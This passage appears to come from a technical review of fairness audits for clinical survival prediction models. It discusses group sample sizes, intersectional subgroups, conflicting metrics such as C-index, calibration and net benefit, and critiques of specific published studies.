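In a fairness audit, these numbers apply to each group separately. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the study recruits everyone in proportion, it needs 72,000 people to reach the looser target in that group and 285,000 to reach the stricter one. Recruiting extra members of the small group would require far fewer people overall. In a group with only 20 events, the same scaling gives a standard error of about 0.44 for the slope. The interval around a slope of 1 would then run from 0.15 to 1.85, so the audit could miss even severe miscalibration.

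Groups may also need different numbers of patients for the same precision, because a group that loses more patients to follow-up must start with more. If 50% of patients left follow-up before three years instead of 72%, the looser target would require 2,400 patients instead of 3,600. Precision also depends on when events occur. With 3,600 patients, the standard error was 0.076 if most events came in the first year and 0.13 if most came in the third. A formula for yes/no outcomes, which ignores censoring, would have given a sample size of only 1,203.

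The spread of risks within a group matters too. When a paper reports only a C-index, Riley and colleagues approximate the standard deviation of the linear predictor, σ, from

D = 5.50(C − 0.5) + 10.26(C − 0.5)³ and σ = D / √(8/π).

The standard error of a slope is roughly inversely proportional to the spread of the predictor, σ. A C-index of 0.69 gives σ = 0.70, and a C-index of 0.60 gives σ = 0.35. A group with half the spread, such as one with a narrow age range, would therefore need about four times as many events to reach the same standard error.

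### Developing models with precise individual risks

A small group also suffers when it contributes few patients to the data used to build the model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, give a method for checking this before development begins. It has six steps:

1. Choose the main predictors, the characteristics that matter for fairness, and the prediction horizon.
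2. Specify how the predictors are distributed together, from an existing data set, a pilot study or synthetic data.
3. Specify a plausible "core model", which assumes that each patient has a constant hazard.
4. Obtain or simulate event and censoring times.
5. Calculate how much information an average patient provides about the model's coefficients.
6. Work out how uncertain each patient's predicted risk would be for a given number of patients.

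The last step uses a formula for the variance of the logarithm of a patient's predicted hazard,

variance = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n,

where x contains the patient's characteristics, n is the number of patients used to build the model, and I is the information matrix from step 5. In this matrix, each patient's weight is their hazard multiplied by their follow-up time, which is the number of events they would be expected to contribute. Precision thus again depends on events. Patients with an unusual combination of characteristics have a large x I⁻¹ xᵀ and get less certain predictions than others. The formula also works in reverse, giving the n needed for a chosen precision.

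The worked example is a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years, based on a pilot data set of 220 women. An older method, designed only to estimate the overall risk well and avoid overfitting, gives a minimum sample size of 355. With that many participants, 95% intervals around individual risks would be 23 percentage points wide on average. If doctors considered chemotherapy above a risk of 20%, women with a true risk of 30% or less would have an average 18% chance of being placed on the wrong side of the threshold. Keeping the intervals in this group under 20 points would require about 920 participants and would lower that chance to 12%.

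Riley and colleagues also compared women before and after menopause, still assuming 920 participants. The average chance of misclassification was 5.9% before menopause and 3.0% after. They link the greater uncertainty before menopause to the smaller share of these women in the pilot data (26%), and they consider the difference too small to be an important fairness concern. The intervals were almost equally wide in the two groups (14 and 13 points on average), so the smaller number of women before menopause probably explains little of the difference. More of these women may have risks near 20%, where a small error changes the decision. A larger study would lower their chance of misclassification, but no sample size would remove the difference between the groups entirely.

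The method covers only the uncertainty from estimating the core model's coefficients. It assumes that the model has the right form for every group, so a model could pass the check and still give precise but wrong predictions for one group because it lacks a predictor that matters there. According to the paper, tree-based methods may also need far more patients than regression.

### Intersections of groups

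Auditing race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects only, say, Black women. But combining characteristics quickly reduces the number of events in each group. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) examined predictions of death in intensive care, a yes/no outcome, by ethnicity, gender and insurance. Their test set had 4,400 stays and 494 deaths. The 30 combinations of five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance had between 9 and 817 patients each, and half had five deaths or fewer.

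The model identified 80.5% of deaths among Black patients. Among Black women, it identified 94.4% of deaths for those with Medicare (17 of 18) and 40.0% for those in the "Other" insurance category (2 of 5). Al Noman and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which suit proportions from small counts because they never go below 0% or above 100%. The intervals are 74% to 99% for the Medicare group and 12% to 77% for the "Other" group. They overlap, but an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02. That would be fair evidence of a gap if this were the only comparison, but 30 intersectional groups make 435 possible pairs, so chance would produce many differences with p-values this low.

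The paper argues that intersections also reveal differences hidden within larger groups, but its evidence is mixed. Among White patients, the share of deaths identified ranged from 68.3% to 78.2% across four intersections with 41 to 101 deaths each. If all four groups were served equally well, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 11 percentage points between the highest and lowest, so the observed gap of 10 points is no evidence of a difference. False positive rates in the same groups ranged from 15.3% to 23.0%. These rates are calculated from survivors, and each group had at least several hundred, so chance would produce a gap of only about 3 points. The observed gap of 7.7 points therefore probably reflects a real difference in false positive rates.

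Many audits leave out small intersections. Al Noman and colleagues limit their main comparison to intersections with at least 100 patients and five deaths. Five deaths are too few for a useful estimate, as the interval from 12% to 77% shows, but a stricter minimum would remove most of the intersections. The patients left out would be those about whom the least is known. Listing every intersection with its number of events at least shows where evidence is missing.

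### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model offers a compromise between trusting a small group's own estimate and ignoring the group. It assumes that the groups' true values vary around a common average μ with standard deviation τ. If a group's own estimate is ĉ, with standard error s, its adjusted estimate is

w · ĉ + (1 − w) · μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the average C-index is 0.75 and τ is 0.03. A small group has an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.064. Its weight w is 0.18, so its adjusted estimate is 0.72. A large group with the same estimate and a standard error of 0.013 would have a weight of 0.84 and an adjusted estimate of 0.62. Under the model, chance accounts for most of the small group's shortfall but little of the large group's.

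If the assumptions hold, this adjustment makes estimates much more accurate on average. For groups with a standard error of 0.064, the typical error falls to 0.027. The adjustment also counteracts the bias in the largest observed gap, because the noisiest estimates move furthest toward the average.

The method can hide the exceptions an audit is meant to find, because it assumes that large ones are rare. If the small group's true concordance is 0.60, the adjusted estimate will average about 0.72, and its 95% interval (0.67 to 0.78) will exclude the true value, while the unadjusted interval (0.47 to 0.73) includes it. In simulations, the calibrated model-based concordance of van Klaveren and colleagues was also too high for the worst-served center.

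The result also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few groups. One common method takes the variance of the groups' estimates and subtracts the part due to sampling error, setting negative results to zero. With six groups, standard errors of 0.03 and a true τ of 0.03, the estimate of τ is zero more than a fifth of the time. Every group then receives the same adjusted value, so the groups appear perfectly equal in the audit because there was too little data. Bayesian versions avoid this by averaging over plausible values of τ, but with so few groups the answer depends on which values the analyst considered plausible beforehand.

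For an intersectional group such as Black women with Medicaid, a model can pull the estimate toward the value expected from the results for Black patients, for women and for Medicaid patients, rather than toward the average of all patients. This uses more relevant information but assumes that the three effects roughly add up, so it can hide a problem specific to the combination, which is what an intersectional audit is supposed to find. It is therefore safest to report the adjusted estimate alongside the raw one, with its interval and the number of events, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the group's own patients.

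## Models that pass on one measure and fail on another

Sonabend and colleagues tested what eight measures detect by introducing faults of known size into 29 survival datasets. They split each dataset at random into two halves, representing an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and damaged between 0% and 90% of the records in the disadvantaged half. In one version they shuffled the patients' characteristics among the damaged records, so that a patient's age or blood pressure was no longer related to the outcome. In the other they deleted the records. They then trained a random survival forest on each half and recorded the gap in performance between the halves, averaged over ten repetitions.

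| Gap between halves | None shuffled | 90% shuffled | None deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's C-index | 0.034 | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.116 |
| Uno's C-index | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.117 |
| Integrated log-loss | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Censored log-likelihood | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Weighted log-likelihood | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.086 |
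| O/E ratio | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.270 |
| D-calibration statistic | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 3.81 |

(The four error scores in the middle rows are relative to a Kaplan-Meier baseline.)

As the share of shuffled records grew, the gap in Harrell's C-index rose at every step, while the gap in D-calibration went up and down. Under shuffling, the D-calibration gap had a statistically significant rank correlation with the share of damaged records, but its regression slope was not significant in either version. Sonabend and colleagues required both to be significant before counting a measure as able to capture bias. They conclude that measures of discrimination are best at capturing bias, but add that these measures ignore calibration.

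The design favors that conclusion. Shuffling destroys the information a model needs to rank patients, so concordance had to fall. With 90% of records shuffled, both records are intact in only about 1 pair of patients in 100. The O/E ratio hardly changed because a forest that cannot distinguish the shuffled patients gives them all roughly the average risk, and so still predicts about the right number of events. If the planted fault had instead halved every predicted risk in the disadvantaged half, the gap in the O/E ratio would have been about 1, while the gaps in concordance would have stayed at the 0.03 or 0.04 produced by chance.

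Deleting records changed the O/E ratio most, but noise probably explains much of that. One dataset had only 167 patients, so deleting 90% of one half left about eight people to divide among three rounds of testing. Each half also had its own forest, whereas a fairness audit usually compares a single model's performance on two groups, so the experiment could not measure errors in ranking patients from different groups against each other.

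Do, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, shortened men's follow-up in the training data and left women's unchanged. They cut the maximum from 15 years to as little as 7 in the blood-protein data from Olmsted County, and from 35 years to as little as 15 in data from the Framingham heart study. Ordinary models' Brier scores for men and women then diverged, and calibration worsened, but concordance changed relatively little. The researchers suspect that unequal follow-up distorts the baseline survival curve, which sets the level of predicted risk.

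### Good ranking and missed cases

A model can rank a group's members well yet leave many of the group's future cases below the cut-off that doctors act on. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, found this pattern in CHARGE-AF. This score predicts whether, within five years, someone will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The researchers tested it in the UK Biobank and two sets of US health records, the larger of which provided 4.75 million people for this analysis.

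CHARGE-AF had a higher C-index for women than for men, and nearly the same one for Black and White patients. Kartoun and colleagues classified everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% as high risk. The table gives the largest gaps they highlight from the larger US dataset, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Classed as high risk | Future cases classed as high risk | Others correctly classed as low risk |
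|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men, ages 65–74 | −33 | −31 | +33 |
| Black minus White patients, ages 75–84 | −23 | −17 | +23 |

CHARGE-AF has a slightly higher C-index for women than for men, but it finds a much smaller share of women's future cases. The score does not use sex, but it uses height and weight, which probably explains part of women's lower scores. It also adds risk for being White, which directly lowers the scores of Black patients. The gaps were smaller in the UK Biobank.

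Whether the gaps are unfair depends on the true risks. If women develop atrial fibrillation less often than men of the same age, even a correct model would probably produce gaps in the same direction. An O/E ratio for each sex would show whether the model underestimates women's risk. Kartoun and colleagues instead rely on the calibration slope and interpret a slope below 0.7 as a general tendency to overestimate risk, but a model with a slope of 0.4 can still predict the right average risk.

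The calibration slope is more useful for the comparison by age. In the same dataset, the C-index fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at ages 85 to 90. A narrow spread of risk among the oldest patients could lower the C-index this much even if the model were correct, but the slope would then be 1. Instead, the slope fell from 1.22 to 0.42, so the score's predictors are much less strongly associated with atrial fibrillation in the oldest patients than the model assumes.

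Kartoun and colleagues also tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, PREVENT's predecessor. Among White women in the larger US dataset, the C-index was highest for those in their 40s, at 0.655, and fell to 0.580 for those in their 70s. The calibration slope was poor for women in their 40s (0.58) and 70s (0.47), and above 0.7 for the ages in between. The equations therefore ranked risk best among women in their 40s, but their predictions for this group were among the most exaggerated, which the C-index alone would not show.

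### Small gaps in a weak model

A model can have small gaps between groups because it ranks everyone badly. Yang and colleagues compared PREVENT with their own model, which they built to predict cardiovascular disease within three years in people with type 2 diabetes, and concluded that theirs is fairer. Across all 4,759 test patients, their model's concordance imparity was 0.006 by sex and 0.031 by race and ethnicity, compared with 0.019 and 0.041 for PREVENT.

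However, 1,108 of these patients had a history of cardiovascular disease, and PREVENT's developers designed it for people without one. That history was also the most important predictor in the new model. The table gives the concordance fractions for the patients without it.

| Model | Women | Men | Black | Hispanic | White | Imparity by sex | Imparity by race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
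| Diabetes model | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.610 | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.006 | 0.065 |
| PREVENT | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.600 | 0.572 | 0.002 | 0.058 |

In this comparison, PREVENT has the smaller imparity on both counts, but the diabetes model ranks patients better in every group. Even the diabetes model's lowest value, 0.610 for Black patients, is above PREVENT's highest, 0.600 for Hispanic patients. A hospital that chose PREVENT for its smaller gaps would rank patients less accurately in every group. A model that ranked patients at random would have an even smaller imparity, close to zero.

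Measuring concordance from 0.5, the value for random ranking, instead of from zero reverses the result. The diabetes model's improvement over random ranking for Black patients is 63% of its improvement for Hispanic patients (0.110 compared with 0.174). For PREVENT, it is 41% (0.041 compared with 0.100).

The differences in imparity are also very small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. PREVENT's figures are doubtful because its pooled C-index for these patients, 0.465, is lower than its C-index for every individual group. The same unexplained mismatch appears in the full test set.

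The diabetes model is better calibrated than PREVENT. In plots for each group, its predictions closely follow the observed risks, while PREVENT overestimates risk, especially for lower-risk patients. Some of that overestimation may come from the comparison, since Yang and colleagues had to approximate three-year risks from PREVENT's ten-year risks. They also tested their model on a random fifth of the same data they used to build it, which gives it an advantage over equations developed on other data.

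### Age, sex or race

The choice of measure can also change which demographic characteristic appears to have the largest gap. In *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 20,000 models to predict the time to an event from medical images: Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, late macular degeneration (a cause of blindness) from photographs of the retina, and death in hospital from chest X-rays. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served groups for DeepHit, a neural network.

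| Images | Groups compared by | AUC gap | C-index gap | Integrated Brier score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | age | 14.2 | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| Brain scans | sex | 7.0 | 15.8 | 2.9 |
| Retina photographs | age | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| Retina photographs | race | 14.0 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Retina photographs | sex | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Chest X-rays | age | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Chest X-rays | race | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
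| Chest X-rays | sex | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

For brain scans, the gap between age groups is larger than the gap between the sexes by AUC and Brier score, but smaller by C-index. For retina photographs, the largest gap is between racial groups by AUC and C-index, but between age groups by Brier score. For chest X-rays, the largest gap is between the sexes by AUC, but between age groups by C-index and Brier score. Someone with the resources to fix only one gap would therefore choose differently depending on the measure.

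Some of the disagreement can be explained without unfairness in the models. Macular degeneration becomes more common with age, and the Brier score depends on the event rate, so the 12.6-point gap between age groups may reflect how many patients in each group developed the disease. Pham and colleagues also tuned the models separately for each measure, so the figures in one row may come from different trained networks.

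They then applied five methods for reducing unfairness to each of the eight comparisons, making 40 combinations. All three gaps narrowed in 12 combinations and widened in one. In the other 27, at least one gap narrowed while another widened. Rebalancing the brain-scan data by sex, for example, cut the Brier gap by 72% and the C-index gap by 25%, but the AUC gap grew almost fivefold, to 34 points. The brain-scan dataset is relatively small, so chance may account for part of this.

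The methods did best where the original gaps were large by every measure. For racial groups in the retina data, all five methods narrowed all three gaps, and the overall C-index fell by at most 1.4%. Across all comparisons, however, no method was significantly better than plain DeepHit in a statistical test.

### Training toward one measure

Developers who want a fairer model usually pick one measure of fairness and tune the model to improve it. Do, Chang and colleagues did this with their method, FAST. It trains a survival model to minimize

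−ℓ + γ · I(A, T),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, A is the patient's group and T is the predicted survival time. I(A, T) is their mutual information, which measures how much the predicted time reveals about the group and is zero when the two are independent. The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose the γ with the smallest gap in Brier scores between groups, provided that the overall Brier score on the validation data rose by no more than 5%.

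FAST was tested with three neural networks on three datasets, comparing men and women in two of them and racial groups in the third. The gap in Brier score between groups narrowed in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The gap in calibration error, which is the average distance between predicted and observed risk, widened in eight. Overall calibration error also rose in eight, while the overall C-index never fell by more than 2.7%. The table shows the results for the blood-protein data, in percentage points.

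| Network | Brier gap | Calibration-error gap | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCox | 1.20 → 0.85 | 1.16 → 1.42 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| DNNSurv | 1.19 → 0.82 | 1.26 → 1.02 | 3.6 → 8.8 |
| DeepHit | 0.93 → 0.74 | 1.15 → 1.61 | 5.8 → 13.8 |

The calibration gap narrowed in only one of the nine cases, DNNSurv, where the overall calibration error more than doubled. Predictions probably got worse for both men and women, with errors closer in size.

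This kind of conflict is expected because FAST pushes the model toward independence, which is incompatible with calibration when groups have different event rates. In the Framingham data, women live longer than men, and FAST moved the predicted survival curves toward the middle of the two observed curves, which overstates women's risk and understates men's.

Hu and Chen use a different approach, distributionally robust optimization, which does not require anyone to name the groups in the training objective. The developer chooses a minimum share α, and training tries to keep the average error low in every subpopulation that makes up at least that share of patients. In practice, it minimizes

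C_α · √[(1/n) · Σ max(Lᵢ − η, 0)²] + η.

Lᵢ is the model's loss on patient i, and η is a cut-off that training also adjusts. Patients with a loss below η add nothing to the sum, so training concentrates on the patients the model fits worst. C_α is a constant that grows as α shrinks.

In a Cox model, one patient's loss depends on other patients, which the theory behind this formula does not allow. Hu and Chen therefore tried three versions. One ignores this dependence, one calculates each patient's loss against a separate half of the data, and one rewrites the Cox loss to remove the dependence. They tuned each version for the smallest concordance imparity, allowing the C-index on validation data to fall by up to 5%. These are the results for men and women in SUPPORT, the dataset of seriously ill hospital patients.

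| Cox model | Imparity | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.603 | 0.230 |
| Robust, dependence ignored | 0.004 | 0.573 | 0.221 |
| Robust, split data | 0.004 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| Robust, rewritten loss | 0.009 | 0.588 | 0.312 |

The first two robust versions have almost identical imparity and C-index. But the split-data version's Brier score is twice the other's, and much worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone at all times. A developer who looked only at C-index and imparity could easily have picked the split-data version, since its imparity was very slightly lower. Hu and Chen leave the effect on calibration to future work.

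Two fairness measures can also conflict. Hu and Chen repeated the tuning with a group score that adapts Keya and colleagues' measure to account for observed outcomes. In the blood-protein data, grouped by age, an ordinary neural Cox model had a group score of 0.0050 and an imparity of 0.003. Robust training tuned on the group score lowered that score to 0.00001 but raised imparity to 0.024. Tuning on imparity instead lowered imparity to 0.001 and the group score to 0.0036.

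The group score and imparity ranked the robust Cox models in opposite orders for racial groups in a breast cancer registry. The two versions with a perfect group score of zero had imparities of 0.023 and 0.028, close to the ordinary model's 0.025. The version with the rewritten loss had the worst group score of the three but cut imparity to 0.013. The zeros are partly an artifact, because the group score excludes differences below a threshold that the analyst sets. Hu and Chen found that the zeros disappeared when they lowered the threshold.

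The tuning target may also explain why an earlier version of the method did badly in the FAST experiments. The researchers tuned it on the Brier gap and compared four racial groups in SUPPORT. The gap in within-group concordance grew by 45%, and the overall Brier score got 38% worse.

### Gaps that close because a group gets worse

The gap between two groups narrows if the model improves for the worse-served group or gets worse for the better-served one. Pham and colleagues added noise to one group's training data. In some tests, the model's performance fell even more for the other group, and the gap shrank.

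Hu and Chen's main results give the imparity but not the concordance for each group. For SUPPORT, limits on the values for men and women can be worked out from the pooled C-index, which must lie between them if all the figures come from the same predictions. With the ordinary Cox model, the pooled value was 0.603 and the gap 0.014, so the worse-served sex had a concordance of at least 0.588. With the split-data version, the pooled value was 0.570 and the gap 0.004, so the better-served sex had at most 0.574. The split-data version therefore ranked both sexes less accurately than the ordinary model ranked the worse-served one.

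The C-index fell from 0.603 to 0.570, a drop of only about 5%, but random ranking scores 0.5, so the model lost nearly a third of its improvement over chance. The rule that allows a 5% fall, which Keya and colleagues also used, is therefore much more permissive for weak models than for strong ones. In the blood-protein data, grouped by age, the same calculation shows that both age groups lost accuracy when the version that ignores the dependence replaced the ordinary model. The pooled C-index fell only from 0.803 to 0.796, a small loss for a 90% reduction in imparity, and the Brier score improved.

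The prostate cancer study by Do and colleagues reports results for each group, which makes the changes easier to trace. They started with a neural Cox model that did not use race as a predictor and retrained it in two ways. One adds a penalty, proposed by Keya and colleagues, for differences between groups in average predicted hazard. The other, worst-group training, repeatedly reduces the loss in whichever racial group the model fits worst. The table gives the concordance on mixed pairs and the integrated calibration index (ICI); a lower ICI is better.

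| Patients | Concordance, baseline | With penalty | Worst-group training | ICI, baseline | With penalty | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |
| Other | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.692 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
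| Largest gap | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.146 |

Before retraining, concordance was 0.021 higher for White patients than for Black patients. After retraining with either the penalty or worst-group training, it was 0.003 higher for Black patients. The fall in White patients' concordance accounts for about two fifths of this change with the penalty, and for a quarter of it with worst-group training.

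This split is hard to interpret, though, because the two groups share most of the pairs involved. If death rates and follow-up are similar across groups, about 90% of Black patients' mixed pairs are with White patients. Those pairs also count toward the White value, so a change in their concordance moves both values in the same direction. For the White value to fall while the other four rise, concordance on pairs from two different non-White groups, which make up only 7% of all mixed pairs, would have had to rise from about 0.58 to 0.72. The paper does not explain such a large change, and the calculation may contain an error.

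Within-group concordance gives clearer evidence of a real improvement for Black patients. Their concordance rose from 0.681 to 0.691 with the penalty and to 0.693 with worst-group training, while that of White patients fell from 0.690 to 0.688 with both. But the largest gap among the five groups barely changed, from 0.023 to 0.021 with the penalty and 0.025 with worst-group training, because Asian patients still had the lowest concordance, at about 0.67. The overall C-index fell from 0.694 to 0.688 and 0.689, respectively.

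These small differences are less certain than the paper's confidence intervals suggest. The reported interval for Asian patients' within-group concordance is only one and a half times as wide as the one for White patients, although the data include 42 times as many White patients as Asian patients. With similar death rates, it should be about six times as wide. Do and colleagues also describe no separate test set, only a training set and a validation set that they used to decide when to stop training.

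The penalty cut the largest gap in the ICI between groups from 0.155 to 0.061, partly by making some groups worse off. It improved calibration for Black patients but made it considerably worse for Hispanic, Asian and other patients. Worst-group training left the largest gap almost as wide as before, yet it improved calibration for three of the five groups, and by far the most for Black patients, whose calibration had been the worst. Choosing between the two methods by the size of the gap would favor the penalty, even though it worsened calibration for more groups.

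Do and colleagues also checked the patients with the highest predicted risks. Among those the baseline model placed in this category, Black patients died sooner than the others, which means the model underestimated their risk relative to other groups. After retraining by either method, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

However, none of the three models produced usable probabilities. The overall ICI was between 0.43 and 0.44, so predictions were off by more than 40 percentage points on average. The overall integrated Brier score was about 0.29 for all three models, again worse than predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone. Do and colleagues nevertheless describe the overall calibration as acceptable. Errors this large may come from a fault in how they computed the survival probabilities, which would make the calibration gaps between racial groups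 unreliable too.

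## Deciding which gaps matter and what to report

Whether a gap between groups is unfair depends on the standard. One standard requires equal performance in every group, another requires a minimum performance in each, and a third is based on how much each group benefits from the resulting decisions. These standards can favor different models. Among patients with no history of cardiovascular disease, PREVENT had smaller gaps between groups than the diabetes model of Yang and colleagues. However, if the minimum concordance fraction were set at 0.61, the diabetes model would meet it in every group and PREVENT would not meet it in any.

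### Equal performance or a minimum for everyone

Most fairness metrics measure equal performance, which is easy to check, but a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the better-served group. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) also point out that equal-sized gaps can differ in clinical importance, so a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60. They prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group, set according to clinical relevance and known health disparities.

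A minimum standard does not account for gaps between groups that all meet it, and those gaps can still do harm. Models tend to get worse after deployment as patients and medical practice change, and Matos and colleagues warn that the groups that benefited least at the start may be the first affected.

The minimum also has to suit the measure. In the earlier example, requiring a C-index of 0.7 would rule out even the perfect model for patients aged 65 to 75. A minimum standard for calibration is easier to defend because, with enough data, a correct model meets it in any group, whatever the case mix.

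### Net benefit in each group

Neither standard measures what patients gain from the decisions, but net benefit does:

net benefit = [TP − FP · t/(1 − t)] / N.

TP (true positives) is the number of treated patients who would have had the event, FP (false positives) is the number of treated patients who would not, N is the total number of patients, and t is the predicted risk at which doctors start treatment. A doctor who treats at 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive offsets 1/9 of a true positive.

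In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients and the threshold is 10%. In both groups, the model identifies 80% of the patients who will have an event and wrongly selects for treatment 30% of those who won't.

| | Group with 20% event rate | Group with 5% event rate |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 240 | 285 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 133 | 8 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 111 | −56 |
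| Subgroup net benefit, nobody treated | 800 | 950 |
| Subgroup net benefit, model used | 867 | 954 |

Net benefit is 16 times as high in the first group, although the model's error rates are the same in both. Even a perfect model could not exceed 50 per 1,000 in the second group, because only 50 of every 1,000 patients there have the event. Comparing the model with the best simple policy in each group is more informative. That policy is to treat everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The model improves on it by 22 per 1,000 in the first group and 8 per 1,000 in the second.

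The last two rows use a measure from Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. They object that ordinary net benefit is zero in every group when nobody gets treatment, even though such a policy does more harm where the disease is common. Their subgroup net benefit adds the share of patients who would stay event-free without treatment:

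sNB = 1 − π + λ · net benefit.

π is the group's event rate, and λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces the risk of the event, assumed to be 0.5 in the table. The first group starts 150 per 1,000 behind the second, and the model narrows this difference to about 88. By ordinary net benefit, the model seems to neglect the second group, but by subgroup net benefit it mostly helps the group that was worse off.

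The result depends on λ and t, which are linked and may differ between groups. If treatment did half as much good in one group but caused the same harm to patients who did not need it, the right threshold for that group would rise from 10% to about 18%.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to 477,558 people in the UK Biobank, using logistic regression to predict type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a predicted risk of at least 15% would join a lifestyle program that cuts the risk by 58%. With no program, the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these values to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66). Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the value for Asian participants by 32, because the model then underestimated their risk.

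Sending a random 5% of people to the program also narrowed the gap, by a reported 25, but only because the unnecessary referrals harmed white participants more than Asian ones. The 25 appears to be wrong. The formula gives 14 with the stated λ of 0.58 and 25 with a λ of 1, so the calculation seems to have left out the treatment effect. If the model results contain the same error, the model narrowed the gap by 28, not 48.

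Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues aim to raise the benefit for the worst-off group rather than make benefit equal across groups. This need not conflict with helping everyone else as long as treatment is unlimited. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) reach a similar position in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They trained models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with penalties for unequal performance or with extra weight on the worst-served group. These methods typically gave no group a higher net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. The conclusion assumes that recorded outcomes are equally accurate in all groups and that nobody has to ration treatment.

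A model's predictions can also become fairer without a clear change in benefit. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied a calculator that estimates whether a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. Its developers had replaced race with two other predictors, which narrowed the gap between Black and other children in the share of infections found. Among 112 Black children, the new version added a recommendation for a urine test by catheter for 27 and dropped it for 7.

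Anderson and colleagues then estimated the expected value of the resulting decisions, based largely on costs of care, and concluded that the gap in this value had not improved. Their evidence is weak. The gap fell from 0.015 to 0.007, and they report a p-value of 0.44 for this change. But the change was about three times its reported standard deviation, which would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.002.

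### Choosing measures to fit the decision

For a waiting list, the order of patients from different groups matters most, so an audit needs cross-group concordance. It also needs each group's ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), because cross-group concordance can differ between groups even when the model is correct.

When resources are scarce, decision-makers may also have to choose between increasing total benefit and helping the worst-off group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this choice for lung cancer screening, assuming that at most 3% of people could be scanned. Lowering the risk threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population, and raising it for everyone else, could increase net benefit within that group by up to 4.2 per 10,000. Overall net benefit would fall by at most 0.8 per 10,000, which means the other four fifths would lose about 2 per 10,000 on average.

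When doctors treat everyone above a fixed risk, calibration near that threshold matters most, because errors there change the true risk at which patients get treated. If the threshold is 7.5%, a patient with a true risk of 30% gets treatment whether the model predicts 20% or 40%. Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking calibrated net benefit, which adjusts each group's threshold to correct for miscalibration. In the earlier group S, where predictions were 0.6 times the true risk, a 7.5% threshold would become a predicted risk of 4.5%. If this adjustment raises the group's net benefit substantially, recalibration will help. If net benefit stays low compared with treating everyone or nobody, the model probably needs better predictors.

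Patients who want to know what to expect need accurate probabilities at several times. In *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025) predict how soon people with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia, partly to help them time treatment. Their model has a C-index of 0.83, but it would have the same C-index if every predicted time were twice as long. For this use, an audit should compare predicted and observed survival curves in each group and report calibration at, say, one, three and five years.

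### A review of 63 fairness metrics

Matos and colleagues searched five databases for papers from 2014 to October 2024 on fairness metrics for clinical prediction models. They screened 820 records, included 42 studies and extracted 63 metrics. (The 2025 preprint counted 41 studies and 62 metrics.) Only 19 metrics were made specifically for health care. Forty-eight of the 63 compare performance between groups, and the other 15 compare predictions without using outcomes. Only one metric, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility.

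The table gives their verdicts on the metrics most relevant to survival models.

| Verdict | Metric | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Gap in AUC | if paired with a calibration measure |
| Recommended | Subgroup net benefit | if there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Use with caution | Gaps in calibration error | need a calibration plot for each group |
| Use with caution | Gaps in Brier score or log-loss | mix ranking with calibration |
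| Use with caution | Gap in the share of events found | depends on the threshold; report with the false positive rate |
| Inadvisable | Concordance imparity | too little validation and detail |
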